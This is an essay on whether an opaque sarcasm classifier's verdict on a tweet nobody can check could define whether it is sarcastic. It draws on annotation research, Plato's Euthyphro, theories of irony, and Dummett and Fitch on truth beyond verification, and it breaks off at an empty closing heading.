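# Can a machine judgement that no human can check define what is true? The case of the sarcastic tweet

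## What is being asked when nobody can check the machine's verdict?

Sarcasm detection is the sorting of texts into sarcastic and non-sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes sarcasm as a form of irony in which the literal and intended meanings of an utterance differ, often to express contempt. Researchers build programs to detect it because it causes errors in other automatic analysis of text. For example, a program that counts praise and complaints on social media will count a sarcastic compliment as praise. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from many examples already labelled by category and then assigns each new text to one of those categories.

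Three people read an invented tweet, "So glad the new bus timetable is finally here," and all three call it sincere. A classifier with a strong record labels it sarcastic. Nobody can reach the author, and the tweet has no hashtag or emoji that would help. The author could be someone who petitioned for a Sunday service for two years and is sincerely pleased, or someone who just lost their 7.40 bus and is being sarcastic.

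One view is that the classifier is wrong, since sarcasm that three competent readers miss hardly counts as sarcasm. Another is that the classifier detected something the readers overlooked. A third, stranger view is that if the machine is the best judge available and nobody can overrule it, "sarcastic" now means whatever the machine classifies as sarcastic. Choosing among these views requires a few terms from machine learning, some of which are less precise than they sound.

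### Labels, ground truth and oracle labels

A label is the category assigned to an item, here "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". An annotator is a person who labels items for a dataset, typically without any contact with whoever wrote the text. The three readers of the bus tweet are effectively annotators. The classifier is opaque, meaning that people can read its verdicts but cannot follow how it reaches them. It outputs "sarcastic", perhaps with a confidence score, and gives no reason that a reader could assess.

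Ground truth means the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a classifier. The phrase came into computing from remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found it in CIA papers from 1964 on aerial surveillance and gives 1965 as the date of its earliest published use in remote sensing. Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020), in *Ground truth to fake geographies*, also link it to aerial reconnaissance photography. In military use, one person interpreted an aerial photograph, and another recorded what was actually on the ground so that the interpretation could be corrected.

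Even in remote sensing, Woodhouse argues, "ground truth" is a colloquial name for what measurement standards call an "accepted reference value", a figure that stands in for the true value when nobody can know the true value exactly. He wants his colleagues to drop the term. In machine learning the stand-in is often a set of human judgements. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) hold in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction. They give the example of a much-used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous on the authority of a field guide. Whoever prepared it put mushrooms of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones, so a classifier that labels one of these edible is marked wrong even if the mushroom is safe to eat.

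We therefore need a second term, the oracle label, for the label an item really has, if it has one, whether or not anyone can observe it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses the term to separate how often a classifier agrees with the annotators' pooled labels from how often it matches the oracle label, two quantities that it says earlier work has often confounded. Anyone with the data can count the agreements with the pooled labels, but in the setting the paper studies, nobody can directly count the matches with the oracle label, either for the classifier or for the annotators. If the readers' vote serves as ground truth for the bus tweet, the classifier is scored as wrong, but that doesn't establish whether it misjudged the tweet.

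### Three questions behind the word "define"

Someone who asks whether the classifier's verdict can define what is true about the tweet may be asking any of three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

The most basic question is whether there is a fact to check, which here means whether the bus tweet has an oracle label at all. Xu and colleagues are less consistent about this than their mathematics requires. In their abstract they first call the oracle "unobserved", and a few lines later they describe language tasks "for which an oracle does not exist"; in the body of the paper they call oracle labels "arguably" unobservable. These are three different claims. An unobserved label is one that nobody has looked at, an unobservable label is one that nobody could look at, and if no oracle exists, there is no label. Perhaps they mean only that such tasks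 come with no ready-made answer key. That is the charitable reading, because they define accuracy as the chance of matching the oracle label, and accuracy would be undefined if there were no label to match.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes between labelling photographs and interpreting sentences. People can be wrong about whether a photograph shows a dog, and a tester can get round their errors by photographing known dogs. But in his view, a sentence means a certain thing "if and only if the average person believes" that it does. If that holds for sarcasm too, the bus tweet does have an oracle label, supplied by the public at large. The classifier could then be right when these three readers are wrong, but only if they happen to be unrepresentative of the public, and it could not be right if everybody disagreed with it.

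If there is a fact about whether a tweet is sarcastic, a machine's verdict could either track it or constitute it. A verdict tracks a fact when it reports something settled independently of the verdict, and constitutes the fact when the verdict makes it so. When a librarian counts the pages of a new book, she is tracking a fact and can miscount. When she assigns the book a shelf mark, she is constituting one. She may choose an inconvenient mark, but the book had no earlier mark for her to get wrong. The claim that a machine's verdict might define the truth about sarcasm is interesting only if it means that verdicts on tweets are like shelf marks. If they are like page counts, even a very good classifier only reports facts that are settled without it.

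A further question is whether people should believe the verdict. Someone might be certain that the tweet has an oracle label, and the classifier might be excellent at tracking such labels, but she would have no reason to believe the verdict if she had never seen evidence that the classifier was good at this. People can also accept a verdict for a purpose without believing it. A bus company sorting its feedback has to put the tweet under praise or complaints, or leave it out. The manager may adopt the classifier's label as office policy while thinking that there is no truth of the matter, or none worth the trouble of finding. The question of belief would become trivial only if verdicts were like shelf marks, because then knowing the classifier's output would be knowing the answer.

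### Plato's version of the question

The standard source for the contrast between tracking and constituting is Plato's *Euthyphro*, a short dialogue about holiness, available in English from the online classics library Perseus. Euthyphro tells Socrates that what is dear to the gods is holy. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so an act could be dear to some and hateful to others, and would then be both holy and unholy. Two classifiers that disagreed about the bus tweet would cause the same problem for anyone who held that a classifier's verdict determines whether a tweet is sarcastic. Euthyphro then redefines the holy as what *all* the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

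For the tweet, the question is whether the classifier's label makes it sarcastic, or whether the classifier applies that label because the tweet is already sarcastic.

Socrates asks this when he and Euthyphro are already supposing that the gods agree, and that they love all holy things and nothing else. Perfect agreement therefore doesn't answer his question. Even if a classifier matched the oracle label on every tweet ever written, it would still be open whether tweets get the label because they are sarcastic or are sarcastic because they get the label. Cunningham's "if and only if" similarly ties meaning to what the average person believes but doesn't specify which explains the other, though he goes on to treat human interpretation as what settles the matter.

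Socrates argues that a thing is a carried thing because somebody carries it, and in the same way a thing is "loved by the gods" because the gods love it. But Euthyphro has agreed that the gods love holy things *because* they are holy, so the holiness has to be there before the love and explain it. Being holy and being loved by the gods are therefore different properties, even if exactly the same things have both. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holiness without saying what holiness is.

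"Labelled sarcastic by the classifier" is a description of the "carried" sort. The tweet has that property because the classifier put out that label, which we could confirm by checking a log file. The dispute is over whether "sarcastic" is a description of the same sort. Anyone who thinks that good classifiers label tweets sarcastic because they are sarcastic makes the same concession as Euthyphro, and needs to explain sarcasm without mentioning the classifier. But Socrates gives no independent reason for the concession at that point, so his argument would not refute somebody who insisted from the start that the gods' love makes things holy. The argument does rule out holding both that the verdict makes the tweet sarcastic and that the tweet's being sarcastic explains the verdict.

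The classifier may also have labelled the tweet sarcastic for a reason unconnected with sarcasm, a possibility the dialogue leaves aside. For example, "so glad" and "bus" may have appeared together in many sarcastic training examples. In that case the verdict neither makes the tweet sarcastic nor depends on its being sarcastic, and if the tweet is sarcastic, the classifier was right by luck. When the classifier is opaque, nobody can rule this out from a single verdict.

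### What "nobody can check" might mean

Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates sorts disagreements by how they end. People who disagree about which of two numbers is greater can settle it by arithmetic, and people who disagree about size or weight can measure or weigh. People who disagree about right and wrong have no such method, and become enemies. The disagreement between the readers and the classifier over the bus tweet resembles one about right and wrong, because there is no scale for sarcasm. But "nobody can check" can mean different things, and in several of those senses it is false of the tweet.

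The readers cannot check the verdict because they have only the tweet's words and their own sense of how it sounds, and they have already used both. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for tweets of their own, one meant sarcastically and three not, and had them explain the sarcastic one and rephrase it without the sarcasm. Three outside readers then judged each tweet in a test portion of the collection. Of the 87 tweets that their writers had meant sarcastically, the majority of readers missed 26. Those 26 made up about 7 per cent of the 348 tweets that the majority judged not sarcastic. That share depends on how common sarcasm is in the collection, and about a fifth of the tweets in this test were sarcastic. Three votes for "sincere" are therefore decent evidence that a tweet is sincere, but they fall well short of a check.

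If a tweet is sarcastic when its author meant it sarcastically, rather than when readers perceive it that way, then somebody could have checked the bus tweet on the day it was posted by asking its author. Some authors also leave evidence of what they meant in the tweet itself. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) looked at 509 tweets from an older dataset that annotators had labelled as not sarcastic, and found that 217 of them contained a tag of the kind other researchers had used as a marker of sarcasm. A tag is imperfect evidence, since people also write "#sarcasm" when sarcasm is the topic. The lack of a tag is even weaker evidence, because none of the tweets in *iSarcasm* had one, including the 777 that their authors had meant sarcastically. The bus tweet's lack of a tag therefore reveals little about what its author meant.

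A verdict that nobody can check today may still be checkable later. The tweet's author may answer a message next month, or a friend may remember the conversation at the bus stop. But the author may also die having forgotten the whole thing. The case as described leaves this open, so the tweet is unverifiable only in the weak sense that nobody can now verify whether it was sarcastic. The philosophical stakes would be much higher if the answer were lost for ever, and higher still if no possible evidence could have borne on it.

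People who cannot check the classifier's verdict on this tweet may be able to check its verdicts on a thousand others whose authors do reply, and that is presumably where a strong record comes from. How far that record supports the verdict on this tweet depends on what the classifier was scored against. If developers scored it against annotators' labels, its record is one of agreeing with people much like the three readers, which makes it odd evidence for siding with the machine against them. A record scored against authors' own reports would be more relevant, at least for intended sarcasm. It would still come only from authors who could be found and were willing to answer, and the bus tweet's author is not one of them.

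People can sometimes confirm an answer they could not have found themselves. Hardly anyone can find the two prime factors of a long number by hand, but anyone patient can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the number. Similarly, people who miss a joke often see it when a friend points to the right word. The three readers did not arrive at "sarcastic", and the label alone gives them no way to confirm it. If the classifier had also turned up an old tweet in which the same author dreaded the new timetable, they would have been much better able to check the label, even with no more skill as readers. The old tweet would show how the author felt about the buses, but how much that confirms the label depends on what makes a tweet sarcastic.

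## What makes a tweet sarcastic?

An old tweet in which the author dreads the new timetable is relevant to the label only if sarcasm depends on her state of mind. Someone who thinks it depends on readers could reply that three people took the tweet being labelled as sincere, and that the old tweet didn't affect their reading because none of them had seen it.

Philosophers call whatever makes a statement true its truth-maker, and "this tweet is sarcastic" has three plausible ones. The first is the author's intention, which determines what researchers call intended sarcasm. The second is how actual readers take the tweet, which determines perceived sarcasm. The third is how a suitably informed audience would read the tweet, whether or not such an audience ever sees it. If the author lost her 7.40 bus and posted in bitterness, the tweet is sarcastic by her intention but sincere by the three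 readers' interpretation. The regulars at her bus stop, who would be an informed audience, would presumably have recognised the sarcasm if they had seen the tweet.

### Grice, echoes and pretence

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explained irony as a case of what he called conversational implicature. People in conversation normally presume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes not saying things she believes to be false. If she blatantly breaks that rule, and doesn't seem to be misleading anyone or refusing to take part, her hearers have to work out what else she means. In his example, A's close friend X has just betrayed one of A's secrets to a business rival. A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know this. They can see that A doesn't believe it, and A knows that they can see it. Unless A is talking for no reason, he must want to convey some related claim, and the most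 obvious one is that X is not a fine friend.

Grice also required the speaker to think that her hearers can work out the implicature. To do that, they need not only the words but also the context, some background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share these. A follower who knew about the 7.40 could reason about the bus tweet as A's audience reasons about X, but the three readers lacked that premise and could not do so, however well they read.

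On this view, the old tweet is weaker evidence of sarcasm than it looks. The author may have dreaded the timetable and lied about being glad because her manager at the bus company follows her account. A liar and a sarcastic writer both say things they don't believe, but only the sarcastic writer wants readers to notice. The old tweet fits both explanations equally well.

One weakness in Grice's account is that the implicature in his own example conveys nothing new, since everyone present already knows what A thinks of X. Popa-Wyatt (2014) describes two later theories in which an ironic speaker expresses an attitude, such as mockery or scorn, rather than saying one thing and meaning another. In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic account, the speaker echoes an utterance or thought that she attributes to someone and "tacitly dissociates herself" from it (Wilson, 2006, *The pragmatics of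 verbal irony*). The person who tweeted about the bus might be echoing the company's cheerful announcement.

Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, inferred from an early version of this account that the ironist must have something earlier to echo. Critics objected that the source is often vague. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, replied that verbal irony is necessarily echoic. But if a general hope that timetables will improve counts as a source, almost any cheerful remark has something to echo, and looking for the source won't help much to check a label.

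*On the pretense theory of irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984) proposes instead that an ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement speaking to an uninitiated audience, and intends her real audience to see through the act. The bus author would be playing someone naive enough to be delighted by a timetable, and the three readers would have ended up as the uninitiated audience, which can happen to anyone who posts irony where strangers can read it.

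These theories can label the same tweet differently. Suppose the author is fairly pleased with the timetable but tweets to mock the company's announcement, which she finds ridiculous. She is being ironic on the echoic account. On Grice's account, the most obvious implicature would be that she isn't glad, but that is neither true nor what she means. A Gricean would have to find some other claim that she was conveying. Someone who checked the label by asking her "Were you glad?" could get a truthful answer and still assign the wrong label. Even so, all of these theorists explain irony by what the speaker is doing, and none counts a remark as ironic merely because a reader takes it that way.

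### Sarcasm that nobody could be expected to catch

Even if intention alone is enough to make a tweet sarcastic, an author cannot make just any tweet sarcastic by privately meaning it so. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar argument in the 1960s about Humpty Dumpty, who claims in *Through the Looking-Glass* to mean "a nice knock-down argument" by "glory". Donnellan argued that he could not have meant that, because intending to do something takes some expectation of bringing it about, and Humpty Dumpty did not expect Alice to understand him. Likewise, communicating sarcasm is, at least in part, intending that readers recognise it, and an author who is certain that no reader could recognise it cannot intend that they will. Grice's requirement that the speaker think her hearers capable of working out what she implies leads to the same conclusion.

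The argument works, but it rules out less than it seems to, because it depends on what the author expects. If she wrongly believes that all her followers know about the 7.40, she still meets Grice's requirement, even though her sarcasm fails. Grice adds that an implicature must be "capable of being worked out". But he also lets hearers rely on knowledge that is only supposed to be shared, so it isn't clear that this condition excludes her.

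The obvious reply to Donnellan's argument is that failed sarcasm is still sarcasm, because the speaker intended it. An invitation lost in the post is still an invitation, even though nobody has been invited, and "sarcastic" seems to work the same way. People who find out that they missed a friend's sarcasm say "I didn't realise you were being sarcastic", which implies that she was being sarcastic all along. This usage is only moderate evidence, but it favours the view that sarcasm depends on what the speaker intends, not on whether the audience recognises it. Sarcasm may not even need an audience. A man who steps in a puddle on an empty street and mutters "lovely" is being sarcastic, and Donnellan's argument doesn't apply to him because he isn't trying to communicate with anyone else.

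A dataset used in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) contains a harder case. The speaker has a date that evening, and a friend called Steve asks what the plan is. The speaker replies, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." On a scale from 1 to 6, the speaker rated this reply 6, completely sarcastic, and the observers rated it 1. The speaker may have had a private joke in mind, misread the scale, or used the word "sarcastic" oddly. It is hard to accept that the rating alone settles whether the reply was sarcastic, because nothing in the exchange suggests what the speaker was mocking or pretending. Someone who intends to be sarcastic has to intend something in particular, such as mocking an announcement, and the bus author could easily say what she was mocking.

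### Actual readers and ideal ones

Uptake is attractive because anyone with access to the readers can check it. If the three readers are the relevant audience for the bus tweet, they have already verified the label, and the classifier is wrong. But somebody has to choose the readers. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier experiment in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled, and annotators of different nationalities disagreed more than those of the same nationality. To limit this kind of variation in their own test, they recruited readers of the same gender and country. The readers still agreed only modestly. Each pair scored between 0.36 and 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

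If readers make a tweet sarcastic by taking it that way, the same tweet will often be sarcastic to one reader and sincere to another. Euthyphro's definition of piety as what the gods love has the same problem, because the gods disagree. We could accept this and call a tweet sarcastic only to certain readers, since some properties, perhaps including being funny, may depend on how suitable judges respond. But then "this tweet is sarcastic" has no definite truth value until someone says which readers count.

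In their 1946 essay "The Intentional Fallacy", the literary critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poet's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging the poem. They made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. A tweet complaining about buses is closer to a practical message than to a poem, although some comic accounts on Twitter are probably closer to literature.

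The philosopher Jerrold Levinson proposed a compromise for literature, called hypothetical intentionalism, on which a work means what a suitably informed audience would most reasonably take its author to have intended. Applied to tweets, this would stop authors from making a tweet mean whatever they like, without leaving the label to three strangers. But the most reasonable guess can be wrong. If the author has complained about the buses every week for a year, and the new timetable finally gives her the Sunday service she wanted, she might post the tweet and mean it. Her informed followers would reasonably take it as sarcastic, so on Levinson's view it would be sarcastic even though she meant it. Yet once she explained, they would say that they had misread her. An informed audience's reading therefore seems to be very good evidence that a tweet is sarcastic, rather than what makes it sarcastic.

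It is also hard to say who could check what an informed audience would think. In *Putting Sarcasm Detection into Context*, Abercrombie and Hovy (2016) had two volunteers judge each of 300 Twitter exchanges, and varied how much context the volunteers saw. Agreement was highest, at about 70 per cent, among volunteers who saw only the tweet they were judging, although Abercrombie and Hovy had expected context to increase it. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.35 for these volunteers and 0.18 for those who saw both tweets and both users' profiles. This is weak evidence that context reduces agreement, because each condition had only about 60 exchanges and some volunteers may have been careless. But it does suggest that seeing a profile doesn't give strangers an insider's understanding. Abercrombie and Hovy concluded that trustworthy labels would have to come from people who share the "common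 ground" of the conversation. For the bus tweet, those people are the regulars at the bus stop.

### How far authors and readers disagree

The choice between defining sarcasm by the writer's intention and by readers' interpretation would hardly matter if the two nearly always gave the same label. González-Ibáñez, Muresan and Wacholder (2011) tested how well outside judges could recover tweeters' own labels in *Identifying Sarcasm in Twitter*. They assumed that the writer of a tweet is the best judge of whether she intended sarcasm. They collected 900 tweets that ended in a tag such as #sarcasm, 900 tagged as happy or similar, and 900 tagged as sad or angry. They dropped tweets in which the tag was part of the sentence, such as "I really love #sarcasm".

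In one study three judges sorted 180 of these tweets, half of them sarcastic, into sarcastic and not. On average they matched the author's tag 66.85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 for guessing. All three agreed on 129 tweets, but 22 of those shared answers contradicted the tag. Judges who sorted tweets into sarcastic, positive and negative averaged 62.59 per cent, and two judges who saw only tweets with emoticons averaged 73 per cent. Some judges said the tweets were too short and had too little context. The simple classifiers in the paper did about as well as the judges.

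González-Ibáñez and colleagues conclude from the judges' poor results that authors' tags make a better standard than outsiders' labels. That reasoning is close to circular. The results were poor only when measured against the tags, so they can't show that the tags are the right standard. The test may also have been unusually hard, because people probably add #sarcasm when they suspect that readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm, and the judges evidently didn't see the tags.

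Oprea and Magdy avoided that problem by asking authors about tweets that had no such tags. The majority of readers missed the sarcasm in 26 tweets and saw it in 50 whose authors had meant none. Those 50 made up 45 per cent of the tweets the majority called sarcastic. For 76 of the 459 tweets, or about one in six, the label therefore depends on whether sarcasm is defined by what the author intended or by what readers perceived. Oprea and Magdy take this to show that third-party labels for sarcasm "should not be trusted". That follows if the labels are supposed to capture intention. But researchers studying perceived sarcasm want to measure readers' responses, and Oprea and Magdy themselves say that audiences' interpretations matter for detecting hate speech.

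Jang and Frassinelli (2025) studied why sarcasm sometimes fails to get across, using 7,036 replies to short descriptions of everyday situations. Each speaker had rated how sarcastic their reply was and how annoyed they had felt, and four to six observers had rated the same two things. Speakers and observers agreed more about sarcasm when the speaker's sarcasm and annoyance were both high or both low. In those cases, observers who judged the annoyance correctly also came closer to the speaker's sarcasm rating. When one was high and the other low, judging the annoyance correctly didn't help. These are correlations in one dataset, but they suggest that observers use signs of annoyance as clues to what the speaker is doing. If so, observers are treating sarcasm as a fact about the speaker.

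Jang and Frassinelli then scored language models against each set of labels, using an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, on examples from the dataset. These fitted the observers' labels better. Where annoyance and sarcasm matched, BERT scored 0.77 against observers and 0.72 against speakers. They also tested four generative models, which produce text as chatbots do, without this training. In the same matching cases, these fitted the speakers' labels better, and a small version of Qwen scored 0.64 against speakers and 0.59 against observers. When sarcasm and annoyance didn't match, the advantage largely disappeared.

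The researchers suggest that generative models take the speaker's point of view by default, and two of the models scored no higher when told to judge as an observer. That explanation is tentative because the two kinds of model differed in training as well as in design, and the generative models had at most about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is safer to conclude that the same verdicts can score differently depending on whose labels count as ground truth.

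### The author as a witness

If intention makes a tweet sarcastic, the intention that matters is the one the author had when she posted it. She is the obvious person to ask, but anything she says later is only evidence of that intention, so she can be wrong about her own tweet.

The person who wrote a tweet may have forgotten what she meant. The oldest tweets in *iSarcasm* date from 2008, roughly a decade before the survey, although most were much more recent. Oprea and Magdy hoped that having to explain the sarcasm would stop people from misjudging their old tweets, but someone who has forgotten can still write a plausible explanation. She may also lie. Someone under attack for a cruel post has a reason to claim that it was sarcastic, and a survey participant who has to supply one sarcastic tweet may pass off a sincere one.

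Oprea and Magdy had a trained linguist check every explanation and discard tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified. This review and the automatic checks reduced the number of sarcastic tweets from 1,236 to 777. So even in a dataset built on authors' own reports, an outsider could overrule the author. That is reasonable if the linguist was judging whether the reports were credible, as a court can disbelieve a witness about her own motives. The survey also asked people to pick their examples, and they presumably picked clear ones. Tweets whose authors were unsure what they had meant are therefore probably underrepresented, and an author's report is least helpful for those tweets.

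An author knows better than anyone what she meant by a tweet, but she might still be wrong to call it sarcastic, because she has no special authority on what the English word means. The linguist sorted the 777 tweets into finer categories and put only 324 under sarcasm in a narrow sense, which required criticism of an addressee, and another 245 under irony. One author had written that the worst part of quitting cigarettes is running into old schoolmates at a vape shop, and the linguist classed that as overstatement.

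Even a truthful author with a perfect memory could have no simple answer about whether her tweet was sarcastic, if her motives were mixed or she was being deliberately ambiguous. The bus author may have been relieved that the timetable had arrived and scornful that it took so long. Grice discusses lines by Blake that can be read in two ways, and argues that the poet is conveying both. He also describes two people who speak obscurely in front of a child so that only the adults will understand. Similarly, the bus author might have wanted her manager to read the tweet as sincere and her friends to read it as a joke. In their 1998 reply to critics, Sperber and Wilson discuss the suggestion that some utterances lie on the border between ironic and not. If a scheme has only two labels, tweets like these may have no correct label for anyone to report.

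### Is the sarcasm in the words?

In *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) distinguishes between "internal" and "external" properties of a message. An internal property, such as whether an image contains nudity or whether a joke is funny, depends only on the content. External properties depend on some fact outside the content, such as whether a claim is true or who sent the message. Cunningham expected classifiers to become about as accurate as people on internal properties, but to have more trouble with external ones because people who want to deceive can produce fakes that look just like the real thing.

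Intended sarcasm is external, meaning that it depends on something other than the tweet's content. The pleased petitioner and the stranded commuter could post exactly the same words, and only one of them would be sarcastic. Cunningham does not classify sarcasm itself, but he mentions a poster who promotes anorexia by making sarcastic statements against it. He lists this among messages that mean one thing to the average person and another to their intended audience. That fits awkwardly with his claim in the other essay that a sentence means whatever the average person believes it means, because by that standard the sarcastic post would count as opposing anorexia.

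Perceived sarcasm is harder to classify as internal or external. He counts being funny as an internal property, but it plainly depends on people as well as on the joke. So "internal" can only mean that the content determines the answer once we have settled who is responding. In that sense, the average reader's verdict on the bare text is internal. The verdict is external if the readers are allowed to know the author, and so is the verdict of an informed audience.

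Facts outside a tweet help to predict its author's label. In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy built models that predicted a tweet's label using only the same person's earlier tweets. On a collection labelled by authors' tags, the best of these reached an F-score of 0.922, while a model that used only the tweet itself reached 0.863. On a collection labelled by annotators, no model using only earlier tweets did better than 0.546, but the best score rose to 0.827 when Oprea and Magdy relabelled the collection by its authors' tags. These models can't have detected anything sarcastic in a tweet they weren't given, so their high scores come from regularities in authors' behaviour, which may partly be just which people habitually add such tags.

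A classifier that reads only the words has to give identical tweets the same label, however good it is. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who would post the bus tweet's exact words mean them sarcastically. The classifier does best by labelling all of those tweets sarcastic, which makes it wrong about the other 30 per cent. If it had only the text of the bus tweet, its verdict may be an excellent guess about what people who write such things usually mean, but the classifier could not tell the commuter's tweet from the petitioner's.

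## Can a tweet be sarcastic if no human could ever find out?

Suppose the bus author was bitter when she posted her tweet, told nobody, and died that evening. Her phone and her other posts are gone. Nothing anyone could now find would distinguish her from the pleased petitioner. If an author's intention makes a tweet sarcastic, was this one sarcastic?

A realist says a tweet can be sarcastic even if no human could ever find out. Loar (1987), in *Truth beyond all verification*, describes a realist about some class of statements as someone who thinks their truth or falsity doesn't depend on our ability to verify or falsify them. Realists can still agree that people usually find out whether a tweet was sarcastic.

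### Lost facts

The best argument for realism here concerns past facts that nobody can check any more. At noon a friend could have asked the author what she meant, but by midnight she was dead and nobody could find out. If the tweet could be sarcastic only while somebody could find out, her death would have changed whether it was sarcastic, even though it changed nothing about how she wrote it. That is hard to believe. Similarly, a detective who finds a burnt letter assumes that it said something, even though she can no longer learn what.

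The same goes for a thought that nobody recorded. The author's scorn may have lasted four seconds and left no trace, but she still felt it. She also knew about it, so one human did know that the tweet was sarcastic, though nobody else can ever find out.

Realists can accept that some questions about sarcasm have no answer. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) describes a 1959 example from Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, about whether a man named Jones, who never saw combat, was brave. Perhaps something in his brain determines the answer, or perhaps nothing does. Similarly, suppose the bus author slept through a day, and we ask whether she would have been sarcastic if she had tweeted then. The event that would have answered this question never took place, so no evidence has been lost. The lost tweet is a better case for realism because its author did mean something by it.

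### Dummett's argument from use

Dummett became the best-known critic of realism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, his anti-realism rests on the idea that understanding a sentence means being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. His model was a dispute in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A realist thinks this could be true of all the infinitely many even numbers even if no proof existed. Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians, think only a proof could make it true.

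Intuitionists therefore don't assume bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. This changes which inferences they accept. Suppose we know that if the lost tweet was sarcastic, its author had read the timetable, and that if it wasn't, she had read it too. A realist concludes that she had read the timetable. Someone reasoning like an intuitionist would first need a way to establish whether the tweet was sarcastic. Dummett thought disputes about the past, the physical world and other subjects should also take this form, and that anti-realism might be right in some and wrong in others.

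Dummett's general argument begins with Wittgenstein's idea that to know what a word means is to be able to use it correctly. Realists think that we understand "the tweet was sarcastic" by knowing what would have to be the case for it to be true. Dummett replies that speakers must show this knowledge in something they do, or nobody could tell whether two people understood the sentence in the same way. Speakers do show it when an author can explain a tweet, since a reader who called the tweet sincere takes that back once she hears that the author meant it sarcastically. But if the lost tweet was sarcastic, nobody can detect that, so nobody can respond to it in this way. Speakers can respond only to evidence they can recognise, so Dummett concludes that their understanding can't go beyond that evidence.

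In *Strawson on Antirealism*, Wright (1979) asks how grasping a state of affairs that nobody may be able to recognise could consist only of "a sensitivity to recognisable circumstances". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* lists a related argument about how people acquire language. Children learn the word "sarcastic" from cases where somebody can tell that a remark is sarcastic, and it is unclear how those cases could teach them to apply the word where nobody can tell.

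Dummett's anti-realist only refuses to assume that the lost tweet must have been either sincere or sarcastic. She doesn't claim that it was sincere, or that it was neither.

Realists usually reply that people understand sentences by understanding their parts. Someone can show that she understands "sarcastic" by talking about her friends, and that she understands the past tense by talking about yesterday's lunch. She can then combine the two without having to show separately that she understands the result. Dummett's defenders can answer that her behaviour in the checkable cases is equally consistent with her using "sarcastic" to mean "what a check would reveal". That is true, but people also say things like "we'll never know whether she was joking", which makes little sense if there may be nothing to know. Ordinary usage therefore seems to favour the realist, although Dummett was willing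 to revise it if he couldn't justify it.

Realists also hold that a concept of truth limited to what people can verify wouldn't be a concept of truth at all, as Wright (1976) reports in *Truth Conditions and Criteria*. Dummett himself came to accept part of this. In *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, Moretti recounts Dummett's example of the seven bridges of Königsberg. Nobody could cross all seven without crossing at least one of them twice. In the example, an observer at each bridge leaves as soon as a certain walker has crossed it, without noting the time. Together, the observers can verify that the walker crossed every bridge. It follows that he crossed some bridge twice, but nobody saw him do it and nobody can now check directly. To keep such deductions valid, Dummett had to count as true what people could have verified at the time, as well as what they can verify now.

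Dummett also wanted to avoid implying, as his earlier view had, that past events drop out of reality when their last traces disappear. He proposed that a statement about an observable event is true if an observer in the right place at the right time would have observed it. Moretti argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a cat kills a parrot while its owner is out. At first, the feathers in the cat's claws justify saying that an observer would have seen the killing. Once the owner has cleaned up and everyone has forgotten, nothing justifies saying so, and Dummett doesn't allow us to assume that there is a definite truth about what an observer would have seen.

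The bus author was there when she wrote the tweet, but "she knew she was being sarcastic" is also a statement about a past that has left no traces, so her presence may not help Dummett much. It is more plausible that the tweet was sarcastic and people can no longer find out.

### Fitch's paradox

Anti-realists have often wanted to hold that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could know it at some time. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that seems to reduce this principle to absurdity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the proof to an anonymous 1945 referee's report, which turned out to be by Alonzo Church.

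The proof needs a truth that nobody ever knows. The lost tweet's sarcasm doesn't qualify, because its author knew about it. Let p be the statement that she blinked an even number of times while typing, and suppose that p is true but nobody counted and nobody will ever know.

1. Assume that every truth is knowable.
2. Assume also that p is true and nobody ever knows that p.
3. Line 2 describes a truth, so by line 1 somebody could know it.
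4. Imagine that somebody does know it. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. This person therefore knows that p, and also knows that nobody ever knows that p.
5. People can only know what is true, so nobody ever knows that p. But the person in line 4 does know that p, which is a contradiction.
6. The contradiction didn't depend on any particular facts about the world, so it would arise in every possible situation. Nobody could know what line 2 describes.
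7. This contradicts line 3. Anyone who keeps line 1 must therefore reject line 2, and must do so for every p. For each truth, then, somebody knows it at some time.

K means "somebody at some time knows that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". The proof starts from ∀p(p → ◇Kp), the fairly modest claim that every truth could be known, and derives ∀p(p → Kp), the absurd claim that every truth is known by somebody at some time.

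If the logic is right, this refutes the unrestricted principle, but it doesn't show that any fact about sarcasm is unknowable. Somebody could easily have learned p by counting the author's blinks, but nobody could know that p is true and that nobody ever knows it. "This tweet is sarcastic" makes no claim about what anyone knows, so an anti-realist can accept Fitch's proof and still hold that a tweet is sarcastic only if somebody could find out.

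### Repairing the principle

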